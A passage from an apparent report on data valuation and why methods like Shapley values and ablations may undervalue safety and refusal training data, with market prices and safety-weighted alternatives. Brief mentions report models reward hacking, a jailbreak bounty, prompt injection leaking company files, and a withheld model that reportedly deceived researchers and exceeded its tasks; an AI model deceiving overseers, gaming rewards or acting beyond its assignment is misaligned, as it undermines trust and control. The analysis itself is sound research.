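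A low value would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers kept the sources at their original sizes. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, while UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts. At most about 550 TruthfulQA examples remained for training after some were set aside for testing and for choosing between saved versions of each model. A source this small could have a low total value even if its value per example is high.

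The test set also contains few TruthfulQA prompts. The researchers took at most 256 held-out examples from each source and drew the 512 test prompts from those, so probably only about 20 came from TruthfulQA. If the TruthfulQA training data improved the answers to those prompts by one standard deviation and changed nothing else, the utility would rise by about 0.04.

None of the three reward models gives a separate safety score. Each may give safe answers some credit, but a single rating does not show how much. An earlier version of the paper used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, so each source had two values. Having both is more informative for safety data because a source can have a positive value for harmlessness and a negative one for helpfulness.

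The values also depend on the base model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language* reports that a preference pair that helps one model may harm another, so a value computed with a small test model may not apply to the model a developer plans to release.

### The same model with different credit

People are likely to notice a change of reward model, but they may overlook other parts of the utility function that have no effect on the final model. Diehl and Wilson, in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that a Shapley value depends partly on how well a model does with very little data. A developer who trains on the full dataset never has to decide how to handle such small subsets.

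Their example is a linear regression with 100 variables, which has no unique solution when fitted to fewer than 100 records. The evaluator could switch to a more constrained regression for the small subsets, or could treat them as no better than having no data. Both choices are reasonable, and neither changes the model trained on all the data.

The earlier example with chat sources A and B and refusal source R shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evaluator decides that one source is too little to train a usable model, and so gives each source on its own a utility of zero but leaves the utilities of larger combinations unchanged.

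| Utility of a single source | A | B | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.44385 | 0.44385 | 0.0024 | 0.8901 |
| Set to zero | 0.31335 | 0.31335 | 0.2634 | 0.8901 |

R's share rises from 0.3% to 30%, although the final model and its score are the same. When R comes second, it now gets credit for raising the utility from 0 to 0.7911, even though nearly all of that gain is chat ability the first source provided. The second row therefore greatly overstates R's contribution. A leave-one-out value would not change, because it never uses small subsets.

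With only three sources, the cutoff affects a third of the subset sizes, so the example exaggerates the effect. In Diehl and Wilson's experiments, the cutoff ranged from zero to 10% of the data. On a credit dataset, they compared each data point's Shapley payout under the cutoffs most and least favourable to it. The median difference was about five times the average payout, and some differences were as large as 15 times the average. The total payouts of random groups containing a tenth of the data also changed, so gains for some members did not fully cancel losses for others.

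### Searching for a favourable utility

An evaluator who wants to favour certain data can search these options without retraining any models. They train models once on a sample of subsets and record the average utility at each subset size, with and without the example. To try another cutoff, they replace the averages below it with an untrained model's score and recalculate the Shapley value. They can then keep the cutoff that gives the chosen data the highest total and defend it by arguing that tiny training sets are uninformative.

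Diehl and Wilson describe a similar search over the relative cost of two kinds of error. It uses a score called net benefit:

net benefit = T − (p / (1 − p)) × F

T is the share of test cases that the model correctly flags, F is the share that it wrongly flags, and a higher p gives false alarms more weight. For a chat model, flagging could mean refusing. If a refusal dataset's Shapley value is 6 percentage points when the utility is T and 5 when it is F, its overall value at p = 0.5 is 6 − 5 = 1 point. At p = 0.6 a false alarm counts one and a half times as much, so the value is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 points. Diehl and Wilson used this range of p, from 0.5 to 0.6, in their experiments. Because the value changes in only one direction as p rises, the best p for any group of examples is always at one end of the range, and the evaluator has to check only two settings.

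Even the scale of the score affects how much credit each dataset gets. Suppose the first dataset added lowers a model's mean squared error from 16 to 4, and the second lowers it from 4 to 1. The first gets 80% of the credit for the improvement. If the evaluator uses the square root of that error instead, the score falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1, and the first dataset gets only 67%. Both scores rank all models in the same order, so a developer who only wants the best model has no reason to prefer either.

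This last change does not affect the leave-one-out ranking, which depends only on the order of the models' scores. But leave-one-out is a poor way to correct the undervaluing of refusal data, because it assigns no value to interchangeable refusal sets.

### How far a ranking survives

*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by four of the UltraFeedback study's five researchers, introduced a way to measure this sensitivity. It treats each training example as a point on a plane. One coordinate is the example's value under one score, such as helpfulness, and the other is its value under a second score, such as harmlessness. Because an example's value is linear in the score, its value under a weighted mixture of the two scores is the same mixture of its coordinates.

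Suppose a chat example has the coordinates (0.3, 0) and a refusal example has (−0.1, 0.6). The chat example ranks higher only if helpfulness gets more than 60% of the weight.

On the plane, each mixture corresponds to a direction, and changing the weights rotates it. The robustness measure R_p is based on how far the direction must rotate before p pairs of examples change places:

R_p = (average rotation needed to reverse p pairs) / 45°

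The average is over all starting directions and cannot exceed 45°, which it reaches when all the points lie on one line through the origin. A value near 1 means the ranking is stable, and a value near 0 means a slight change of weights reorders many examples.

Tamine and colleagues tested the measure on small classification datasets, using 100 training examples from each. They also compared the rankings under accuracy and F1, a score that balances missed positive cases against false alarms. The table gives Kendall's τ between those two rankings, and R_p for 500 of the 4,950 pairs.

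| Dataset | τ, Shapley | τ, Banzhaf | R₅₀₀, Shapley | R₅₀₀, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

On the credit data, examples with high Shapley values for accuracy tended to have low ones for F1. An average rotation of about 4° reversed 500 pairs in the Shapley ranking, while reversing as many in the Banzhaf ranking took 37°. On the Titanic data, an example's effects on the two underlying scores were most closely related in medium-sized subsets, to which Banzhaf gives more weight.

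Banzhaf rankings are not stable under every change, though. On the breast data, where accuracy and F1 agreed almost perfectly, the correlation between the accuracy and log loss rankings was only 0.18 under Banzhaf and −0.59 under Shapley (log loss is a score based on predicted probabilities). R_p covers only mixtures of the scores the evaluator chose, which did not include log loss. Similarly, a ranking could be very stable across mixtures of helpfulness and writing quality but change completely once the evaluator adds a safety score.

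The measure can also miss a change that affects only a few examples. If one of 100 training examples is a refusal, moving it from last place to first reverses just 99 pairs. R₅₀₀ requires 500 reversals, so it could be high even if the refusal's rank depended entirely on the weights. An evaluator interested in safety data would need to track those examples' ranks separately. Tamine and colleagues motivate their work with the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness but do not test the measure on it.

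### Defaults and deliberate choices

The Shapley axioms do not prevent any of these problems, because they specify how to divide a utility but not which one to use. In the three-source example, 0.0024 and 0.2634 are both correct Shapley values for R under different utilities.

A developer can therefore undervalue safety data by accident. OpenDataVal, a software package for data valuation, ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset or learning algorithm, and its users may never notice that they have made this choice. Developers who adopt a popular general-purpose reward model without checking how it rates refusals are similarly accepting a default, and this one is probably more important for chat models.

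The same undervaluation can be deliberate. A buyer who wanted the refusal dataset in the net-benefit example to look worthless could set p to 0.6 and argue that over-refusal drives customers away. The supplier could argue that harmful answers are worse and that p should be 0.5. Both could calculate correctly and give plausible reasons, and nobody could tell from the resulting value whether the buyer chose p before or after seeing its effect on the price.

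Diehl and Wilson note that an honest evaluator can use the same search to measure how much the values depend on such choices. For R, the search would give a range from 0.3% to 30% of the total, so both sides would know not to base a payment on either figure before agreeing on how to treat small subsets.

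## What data buyers pay for

In the last few examples, buyers paid suppliers by score. Accounts of the real market from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe developers who pay for hours, tasks or access, then decide afterwards whether the data was worth what they paid. If valuation methods reduce spending on safety data, they probably do so by influencing those later decisions.

### Hours, tasks and simulated offices

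Much of the data that developers buy comes from professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters looking for lawyers, doctors and engineers to teach and grade models. In *Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Ifeng, an out-of-work writer takes a job with Mercor, which sells training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote requests a chatbot user might make, ideal answers to them, and long lists of criteria for judging other answers. Nobody told the writer which developer wanted the data or why, so the writer could not ask for a price based on what the data contributed.

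Developers also buy reinforcement learning environments. In these simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader usually scores its attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this business for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* covers the cheaper end, where companies copy the websites of firms such as DoorDash. *The Ferocious AI Data Companies* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives asking prices for records of people using real software.

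| What the developer buys | Reported price or pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copywriter's time | from $45 an hour | Ifeng |
| Lawyer's time | $400 an hour | PYMNTS |
| Record of a user's behaviour | up to 1,000–3,000 yuan (about $150–$440) | Huxiu |
| Record of a work task with every step | up to about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Huxiu |
| One reinforcement learning task | usually $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain |
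| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared rights. The data often costs less than the computing used to train on it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs per task during training.

A licence gives an AI developer access to existing content, usually for an annual fee. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year under an agreement that covers model training.

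Some developers also pay people to find failures. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions. Only the first such prompt could win the full prize, which fits the pattern in attack data, where the first report of a weakness is worth far more than later ones. Of these arrangements, this comes closest to putting a price on a contribution to safety. But the prize pays only for the discovery, and the developer still has to produce the training examples that fix the weakness.

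### How much goes to safety

AI developers spend large sums on data. The data vendor Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese account of a report by The Information. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

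Spending figures for a single buyer can differ by more than a factor of two. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year on environments for coding and computer use, and projects three to five times as much in 2026. Even if "tens of millions" meant $90 million, five times that would be $450 million, less than half of $1 billion.

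None of these figures separates safety data from the rest. The main fields in Barber and Denain's interviews are maths, coding and office work, with no category for safety. Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic work through fields such as finance, law, cybersecurity and science roughly in order of economic value. So most outside purchases are probably meant to improve capabilities.

Purchases from outside suppliers are a poor guide to developers' total spending on safety, because developers also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. For example, the cost of training GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, would not appear in any supplier's revenue. It is therefore unclear whether developers spend little on safety data, and even less clear whether they spend too little.

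Buyers already pay for one property that matters for safety, which is resistance to reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named it as the most important quality of an environment. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. A grader that the model can fool is also useless for teaching it office work, so even a buyer interested only in capabilities has reason to insist on a good one. Buyers have less commercial reason to pay for refusal examples.

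### Does anyone price data by its value to the model?

Suppliers seem to set most prices based on cost. According to Huxiu, they base their quotes largely on what experts usually earn for similar work and how long the work takes. Writing grading criteria, building the environment and checking for errors can add to the price.

At $400 an hour, two hours of a lawyer's time cost $800 whether the lawyer corrects contracts or decides which requests for help with fraud a model should refuse. Mercor pays its experts about two-thirds of its revenue, and at that ratio the developer would pay about $1,200 in both cases. A low valuation could lead the developer to order fewer refusal examples, but it would not make them cheaper.

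These accounts name no buyer that sets prices by Shapley values, influence scores or a formula based on benchmark gains. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such scores as "widely used for credit assignment in data markets", but it cites research papers for this and identifies no buyer. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Shapley-based payment rule for firms that buy fine-tuning data in stages.

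The closest thing to a data valuation method that buyers use in practice is the ablation, a training run with some of the data removed. Huxiu reports that developers have begun to run ablations and calculate the return on their data purchases, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data they found in disarray. One team in the article divides what its model does into more than twenty basic abilities and eighty or ninety areas of use. It adds data for each, adjusts the mix and checks which abilities have improved. Wing VC similarly says that the choice of supplier depends closely on research impact. The commentator seanzcai argues in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that data is most immediately valuable when it helps a model improve on a metric people care about.

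This suggests the hypothesis that a developer that renews data contracts based on ablations will buy too little safety data if its benchmarks leave out safety. In Tülu 3, for example, the safety data ranked first of the four parts of the mix when the average included safety, and last when it didn't. A developer that could afford to renew only one of four such contracts would choose the safety data under the first average and drop it under the second.

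No public evidence shows that a buyer has made this mistake in a real purchase. The team with the long list of abilities would avoid it if the list included refusing harmful requests. Comparing a developer's purchase records from before and after it added safety tests to its assessment of suppliers would be a good way to check.

### Tasks the model already passes

Buyers of reinforcement learning tasks also filter them by how often the model passes, which could exclude some safety tasks. This kind of training compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested that developers might discard a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

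That makes sense for spreadsheets. But suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 1,000 attempts. A trial of 64 attempts has about a 94% chance of finding no failures, and the buyer would reasonably conclude that the task was not useful for training. If users made a million such requests, the model would still give about 1,000 dangerous answers. A buyer would need many more attempts or a harder version of the request to see that the task was useful.

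### Buying three copies of the same thing

If developers started to buy data by score, they could choose badly even with perfectly accurate scores, because high-valued examples can duplicate one another, as earlier sections showed. Patel and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much worse this duplication can make the selection.

Suppose a supplier offers twelve attack examples, three each of four kinds. One example protects the model against all attacks of its kind, so the three examples of each kind are interchangeable. Role-play attacks make up 28% of the test and the other three kinds 24% each. The developer can afford three examples.

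Each role-play example has a Shapley value of 28/3 = 9.3 percentage points, and each of the others has 24/3 = 8. The three role-play examples therefore score highest, but together they protect against only 28% of attacks. One role-play example and one each of two other kinds would protect against 76%. In Patel and colleagues' general version, a developer that buys the k highest-scoring examples gets only about 1/k of the best possible result, so the relative shortfall grows with the budget.

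All twelve leave-one-out values are zero, so the developer has to choose at random. That would do little harm here, but it would do serious harm in a catalogue full of duplicates of nearly worthless data. Choosing at random with probabilities proportional to Shapley values can fail in a similar way, because many kinds of low-value data can together account for most of the purchases.

A developer can avoid the problem by buying one example at a time and recalculating the value of the rest after each purchase. After it buys one role-play example, the other two are worth nothing, so it moves on to another kind. If extra data never hurts and each item is worth less the more the developer already has, this method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible result. In the example, three purchases take 12 + 11 + 10 = 33 valuations. Each valuation may need a training run, so the method is manageable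 for a dozen suppliers but not for a million examples.

Fixed scores work better when the items overlap less. Suppose returns still diminish, but every item keeps at least half its stand-alone value when the developer already has everything else. Choosing by leave-one-out value then guarantees 39% of the best possible result, and choosing by Shapley value guarantees 22%. Interchangeable refusal sets keep none of their value when the developer already has the others, so both guarantees are zero.

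Developers seem to place little value on data that repeats what they already have. Huxiu reports that a developer may rework 100,000 purchased examples into 300,000, and that suppliers can hardly ever sell that developer the same material again. A supplier that has covered one branch of law has to offer another.

Reworked copies can also reduce what the original's author is paid. If nine of the ten interchangeable refusal sets in the earlier example were machine-made paraphrases of the tenth, the original's author would get only a tenth of the credit. *Rethinking Data Value* instead averages only over orders in which the original comes before its copies, which gives the original all the credit and the copies none. This would better reward somebody who finds a new attack, but the buyer would have to establish which version came first.

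### Data that works only in combination

Some data is useless until the developer has other data to go with it. Patel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must find a boundary at 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1. We can treat points below 0.5 as harmless requests and points above it as harmful ones. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the nearest training examples on either side. If it has examples from only one side, it gives every request the same label.

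When trained on only one harmless example at 0.4, the model accepts everything and is right half the time. Adding another harmless example at 0.3 changes nothing. When trained on only a harmful example at 0.6, it refuses everything and is also right half the time. When trained on the examples at 0.4 and 0.6 together, it is always right. A developer that tested each supplier's data separately could therefore reject both, even though buying both would give it a model that is always right. In real chat models, training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones reduces over-refusal, and these requests may complement refusals in the same way.

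A kind of data may also have no effect until there is enough of it. Patel and colleagues construct cases in which the amount needed varies by kind and the buyer does not know it in advance. No method of choosing does well in these cases, even buying one example at a time. If it takes about 20 examples to find out whether a kind will ever be useful, a developer with a budget of 200 gets on average at most a fifth of the best possible result. A developer that tested ten examples of an unfamiliar attack and saw no improvement might therefore cancel the order shortly before the data would have started to help.

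Such jumps become rarer as the existing data gets broader. In the classifier example, the largest jump averages at most 4/m once the developer has m random examples. Patel and colleagues measured the same trend in two small experiments, one on a standard tabular dataset and one on handwritten digits. So scores for additional chat data should be fairly reliable for a developer that already has plenty of it. Scores for data on a new kind of attack may be less reliable, because the developer may have nothing like it.

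They advise removing duplicates, making sure the data covers every relevant area, and only then choosing by score, preferably scoring groups of examples rather than single ones. A buyer of safety data would first get some examples of each known kind of harm, then use scores to decide what to buy more of.

### Suppliers unlike the average

Buyers often have to choose a supplier before they can train on its data. Markets such as Datarade and Snowflake let them look at a small sample first. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Distribution Valuation*, propose a way to score suppliers from such samples:

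value of supplier i = − d(data of supplier i, reference data)

The distance d, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between a function's averages over two datasets, across many functions. Ideally, the reference is a sample of the data the buyer wants. If the buyer has no such sample, Xu and colleagues use an equal mixture of all the suppliers' data.

This mixture disadvantages a supplier with unusual data. If two suppliers offer identical data and a third offers data at distance d from theirs, the mixture is two-thirds the common data and one-third the unusual data. A supplier's distance from the mixture is proportional to the share of the mixture that differs from its own data, so the two identical suppliers are d/3 away and the third is 2d/3 away. With nine identical suppliers and one different one, the distances are d/10 and 9d/10.

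This calculation doesn't measure the quality of the data. The unusual supplier might be selling rubbish or be the only one with examples of a new attack. A company could also improve its score by selling the same data under two names, since each name would count separately in the mixture.

Xu and colleagues assume that each supplier has some of the right data mixed with some outliers, so differing from the other suppliers is a fault by definition. It was a fault in one of their tests, where the buyer wanted images for a CIFAR-10 classifier and some suppliers had mixed in more images from CIFAR-100, which has other classes. With a proper reference set, the scores correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy of models trained on each supplier's data. With the mixture of suppliers as the reference, the correlation was 0.56, which is still useful. Without a proper reference, the correlation for class-wise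 Shapley fell from 0.89 to −0.87.

The justification for equal weights is that they are the safest choice for a buyer that knows nothing about the suppliers. But a developer looking for safety data usually knows something about what it needs. If it used a set of recent attacks as the reference, the supplier with similar attacks would score highest, however unusual its data was.

### Cheap substitutes

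Even a developer that valued data perfectly might spend little on refusal examples, because many cost almost nothing to make. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write their safe responses, and ReSI generates attacks automatically. An accountant may need to check the answer to a hard tax problem, but most current models can already write a competent refusal to a request for help with burglary.

Buyers also need few examples of ordinary refusals, since the benefit levels off quickly. A thousand examples at $1,000 each would cost $1 million. By comparison, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A well-informed buyer would probably choose a small budget for ordinary refusals.

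This explanation is less convincing for specialised harms. A model may fail to identify which details of a laboratory procedure are dangerous, and a developer that relied on its judgement would reproduce those gaps in training. The developer may need to pay a biologist as much as it pays a lawyer. Automated attacks can also be expensive, as GPT-Red was. Cheap substitutes could therefore explain why developers spend little on common refusals, even if they still buy too few examples of rare harms.

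### When strangers bear the harm

A developer can also know exactly what safety data does and still have little reason to pay for it, because most of the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers. In the earlier example, a harmful answer cost the developer $1 in lost business and a stranger $20. Suppose a dataset costs $50,000 to produce and would prevent 10,000 such answers. It is worth $210,000 in total but only $10,000 to the developer, so the developer doesn't buy it.

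Over-refusal annoys paying customers, so a developer that counts only its own losses will notice nearly all the damage that refusal examples do but only a small part of the good. Adding a safety score to its benchmarks would not change this unless the developer had a reason to care about the score.

Not all safety data has this problem. A prompt injection that makes an AI agent leak a company's files harms the customer paying for the agent, who may well choose a competitor next time. If harm to strangers is an important cause of low spending, developers should spend more on resisting prompt injections than on refusing to write fraudulent letters, relative to the harm each causes. If poor valuation is the main cause, better tests should be enough to increase spending on both. The public figures are too coarse to test these predictions.

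### Reasons to pay more

Liability can make a developer count some of the strangers' losses. If courts made it pay a quarter of them, each harmful answer would cost it $1 + $5 = $6, and the dataset would be worth $60,000 to it, more than the $50,000 price. Any share above a fifth would also justify the purchase. But victims have to discover that a model contributed to the harm and then prove it, which would be difficult for someone who received one fraudulent letter among thousands.

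Bad publicity could have a similar effect. If one harmful answer in 10,000 became a news story that cost the developer $100,000 in business, the average cost per harmful answer would rise by $10, and the dataset would be worth $110,000 to the developer. This gives the developer a strong reason to prevent answers that look shocking in a screenshot, but less reason to prevent harm that nobody traces back to the model.

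Regulators can create demand more directly by fining developers for particular failures or requiring tests. A model that fails a test may not reach the market, so data that helps it pass becomes valuable even if no customer asks for it. Developers will spend the extra money mostly on data about the harms tested. A regulator that tests only common harms would therefore do little for suppliers of data on rare ones.

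A company's legal form may also matter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore justify spending money to protect strangers, but the duty doesn't specify how much of the stranger's $20 they should count.

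## Measures that credit safety contributions

A developer that wants to protect strangers still has to identify which training data helps. Class-wise Shapley values and influence scores for refusals can partly do this. Four other proposals change the utility function. They score safety separately, make it a condition for releasing the model, count only the worst outcomes, or measure how well the model does its intended job.

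### Separate values for capability and safety

The simplest change is to give each dataset two values, one for ordinary prompts and one for dangerous ones, and let the buyer weight them. Shapley values are linear, so the buyer can apply the same weights to a dataset's two Shapley values. The table shows this for chat sources A and B and refusal source R from the earlier example.

| Source | Value for ordinary score | Value for dangerous score | Combined, 1% weight on safety | Combined, 30% weight on safety |
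|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.448 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.314 |
| B | 0.448 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.314 |
| R | −0.007 | 0.900 | 0.002 | 0.265 |

Scoring safety separately also makes R's value easier to measure. On a test of 1,000 mostly ordinary prompts, the sampling error was about 0.01, larger than R's combined value of 0.0024. On 1,000 dangerous prompts, the error is about the same, but R's value is 0.9.

The buyer can base the weight on costs as well as traffic. Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous, a harmful answer costs $21 (the developer's $1 plus the stranger's $20), and a failed ordinary answer costs $0.50. The amount at stake per prompt is 0.01 × $21 = $0.21 for safety and 0.99 × $0.50 = $0.495 for everything else, so safety gets about 30% of the weight. A supplier might dispute the $0.50, but both sides can see it. They should agree on it before anyone calculates the values, because *Semivalue-based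 data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* demonstrated how easily an evaluator can search for a favourable utility.

Tamine and colleagues note that the same approach extends to more than two scores, so over-refusal could have its own score. They also caution that a developer that trains only on the highest-valued examples may have to choose them again and retrain whenever its priorities change.

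### Selecting medical data with a separate safety objective

In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a separate safety objective to choose training data for medical chat models. They started with about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the replies from 1 to 5 for potential harm to patients, and only 28% got a 1 or 2, which count as safe.

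The same model then rewrote 45,000 replies to make them safer, and clinicians reviewed 25,000 of these, which became the safe set. The other 20,000 became candidates for training, along with 5,000 original replies graded 4 or 5. The selection method, S-BDS, did not see the grades. It gives each candidate i a weight σ(i), then adjusts the model and the weights together to minimise

(1 − γ) × (average loss on the safe set) + γ × (average of σ(i) × loss on candidate i) + λ × (concentration of the weights)

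The first term trains the model on safe replies. The second shifts weight towards candidates that the model already predicts well, which tend to resemble the safe replies. An accurate but unusual reply could therefore lose weight along with the dangerous ones. The last term keeps most of the weight from going to a few candidates. In one test, SEAL, an earlier method without this term, gave 42% of the weight to 5% of the examples, compared with 13% for S-BDS.

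Shi and colleagues kept the 80% of candidates with the highest weights and fine-tuned two models on them. The table shows how often each model gave safe answers on a patient safety test and how it scored on a separate test of medical ability.

| Training data | Llama: safe answers | Llama: medical ability | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: medical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 candidates | 57.3% | 15.1% | 79.8% | 30.8% |
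| Random 80% | 62.9% | 14.6% | 81.8% | 31.2% |
| 80% chosen by SEAL | 64.7% | 18.9% | 82.6% | 31.3% |
| 80% chosen by S-BDS | 69.3% | 19.0% | 85.6% | 31.8% |

S-BDS gave the safest models without reducing medical ability. But discarding a random 20% of the data also raised Llama's safe answers by 5.6 points, which is more than S-BDS's lead over SEAL, so some of these differences are probably noise. The methods also discarded 20% of the candidates, exactly the share that were high-risk originals. This made selection unusually easy, since a real buyer wouldn't know how much to discard.

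Another experiment varied the mix between this safety-oriented data (the safe set plus the selected candidates) and 50,000 unscreened exchanges. When the safety share rose from zero to 100%, Llama's safe answers rose from 38.0% to 74.7%, while its medical ability went from 19.9% to 19.8%. Qwen's safe answers rose from 69.7% to 86.3%, and its medical ability fell from 33.5% to 33.0%. A buyer that measured only medical ability would see almost no difference between the two kinds of data. Both models scored highest on medical ability with an equal mix, so adding safety data improved both scores at first.

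### Safety as a condition for release

In a weighted sum, a high ordinary score can offset a low dangerous-prompt score. With a 30% weight on safety, a model trained on chat sources A and B still scores 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63, though it never refuses anything. A developer that wouldn't release such a model could instead set the utility to the ordinary score if the dangerous-prompt score is at least 0.8, and to zero otherwise.

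The buyer cannot calculate this from the separate values, because the condition is not a weighted sum. More generally, Shapley values discard a lot of information, as Tian and colleagues explain. With three sources, three values summarise the utilities of seven combinations, so very different utilities can produce the same values. The buyer has to use the scores for each combination instead.

In the example, A and R together have a utility of 0.79, as do B and R, and all three have a utility of 0.89. Every other combination has a utility of zero. R adds 0.89 in the two orders where it comes last, 0.79 in the two where it comes second, and nothing in the two where it comes first. Averaging over the six orders gives R a Shapley value of 0.56, and A and B get 0.165 each. R now receives 63% of the total, compared with 0.3% in the original example.

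Developers sometimes withhold a model for safety reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model was also expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

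Under a strict release condition, all the data used to train GPT-6.1 Astra would have had a combined utility of zero, however much it improved the model's abilities. Data that corrected the deception would have been worth as much as the whole release, because the condition credits whatever data gets the model to pass the test it is failing. Refusal examples might have added no value, since the reported failures did not involve harmful requests. Neither article suggests that OpenAI uses the condition to value individual datasets.

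Zero is probably too low a value for a model that fails the safety test, because the developer can keep selling the previous one. Suppose the previous model passed the test and scores 0.85 on ordinary prompts. The new model is then worth only its improvement, 0.89 − 0.85 = 0.04. All three sources are necessary for that improvement, so each gets a third of it.

### When everything is necessary

A release condition can also give too much credit to safety data. Suppose one chat source provides all of a model's ordinary ability, with a score of 0.9, and the developer requires the model to pass nine safety tests. Passing each test depends on a different small dataset. All ten sources are necessary, so they split the score equally and each gets 0.09. A supplier of 50 safety examples would then earn as much as the supplier of the entire chat corpus.

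Competition would reduce the value credited to refusal data. If two suppliers offer interchangeable refusal sets in the A, B and R example, each set gets 0.21, and the total falls from 0.56 to 0.41. With ten such sets, the total is 0.13. So the condition rewards data that is necessary and hard to replace, which seems reasonable when only one supplier has found a new attack. It could still lead to large payments for a dataset that cost very little to produce.

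The threshold also gives no credit to data that raises the dangerous-prompt score from 0.9 to 0.99, although that data prevents nine out of ten of the remaining harmful answers. A model could fail on every example of a rare harm and still pass. The developer could set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, but more datasets would become necessary. And if a model's true score is 0.82, a test of 100 prompts will put it below 0.8 about a quarter of the time, so a dataset's value could jump between zero and most of the total by chance.

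### Valuing data by the worst cases

An average can hide rare disasters, so a cautious developer might value data by what happens when things go badly. *DeRDaVa* (Tian, Sim and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, Risk-DeRDaVa. The risk is that suppliers will withdraw their data, for example under European or Californian privacy law, and that the model will get worse as a result.

The developer first estimates how likely each supplier is to stay. Each combination of sources then has a range of possible utilities, depending on who leaves. The basic method, DeRDaVa, averages all the possible utilities for each combination and calculates Shapley values or another semivalue from the averages. Risk-DeRDaVa averages only the worst fraction α of those utilities, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk.

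In the earlier example, either of two interchangeable refusal sets, R1 or R2, gives a score of 0.9. Suppose R1's supplier is certain to stay and R2's has a 70% chance of staying.

| Method | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DeRDaVa | 0.585 | 0.315 |
| Risk-DeRDaVa, worst 60% | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Risk-DeRDaVa, worst 30% | 0.9 | 0 |

In the worst 30% of cases, R2's supplier has left, so R2 gets nothing. This could be useful to a developer that relies on a few suppliers for its safety data. In one test, DeRDaVa also gave a redundant source a higher value than Banzhaf did when that source was likely to stay and the others were less likely to. A second refusal set is worth having if the first might disappear. But the method gives no extra credit to data about dangerous prompts.

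A developer could apply the same measure to prompts instead. Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 100 and a failed ordinary answer has a loss of 1. Without R, the 1% of prompts with the highest losses all get harmful answers, so their average loss is 100. With R, only a tenth of the worst 1% get harmful answers and the rest get failed ordinary answers, so the average falls to 10.9 and R gets a great deal of credit.

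However, the average cost over all prompts also falls, from 1.10 to 0.21, so stating the costs is enough to give R a high value. Looking only at the worst 1% goes further and mostly ignores ordinary performance, including over-refusal. It also relies on just ten prompts from a 1,000-prompt test. Because the measure isn't a weighted sum, the buyer can't calculate values for several tests separately and add them up.

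### Why dangerous events are hard to learn from

The remaining proposal is to measure how data affects performance on the task that matters. Driving is a good test case because a car that drives well most of the time can still be dangerous, and accidents are very rare.

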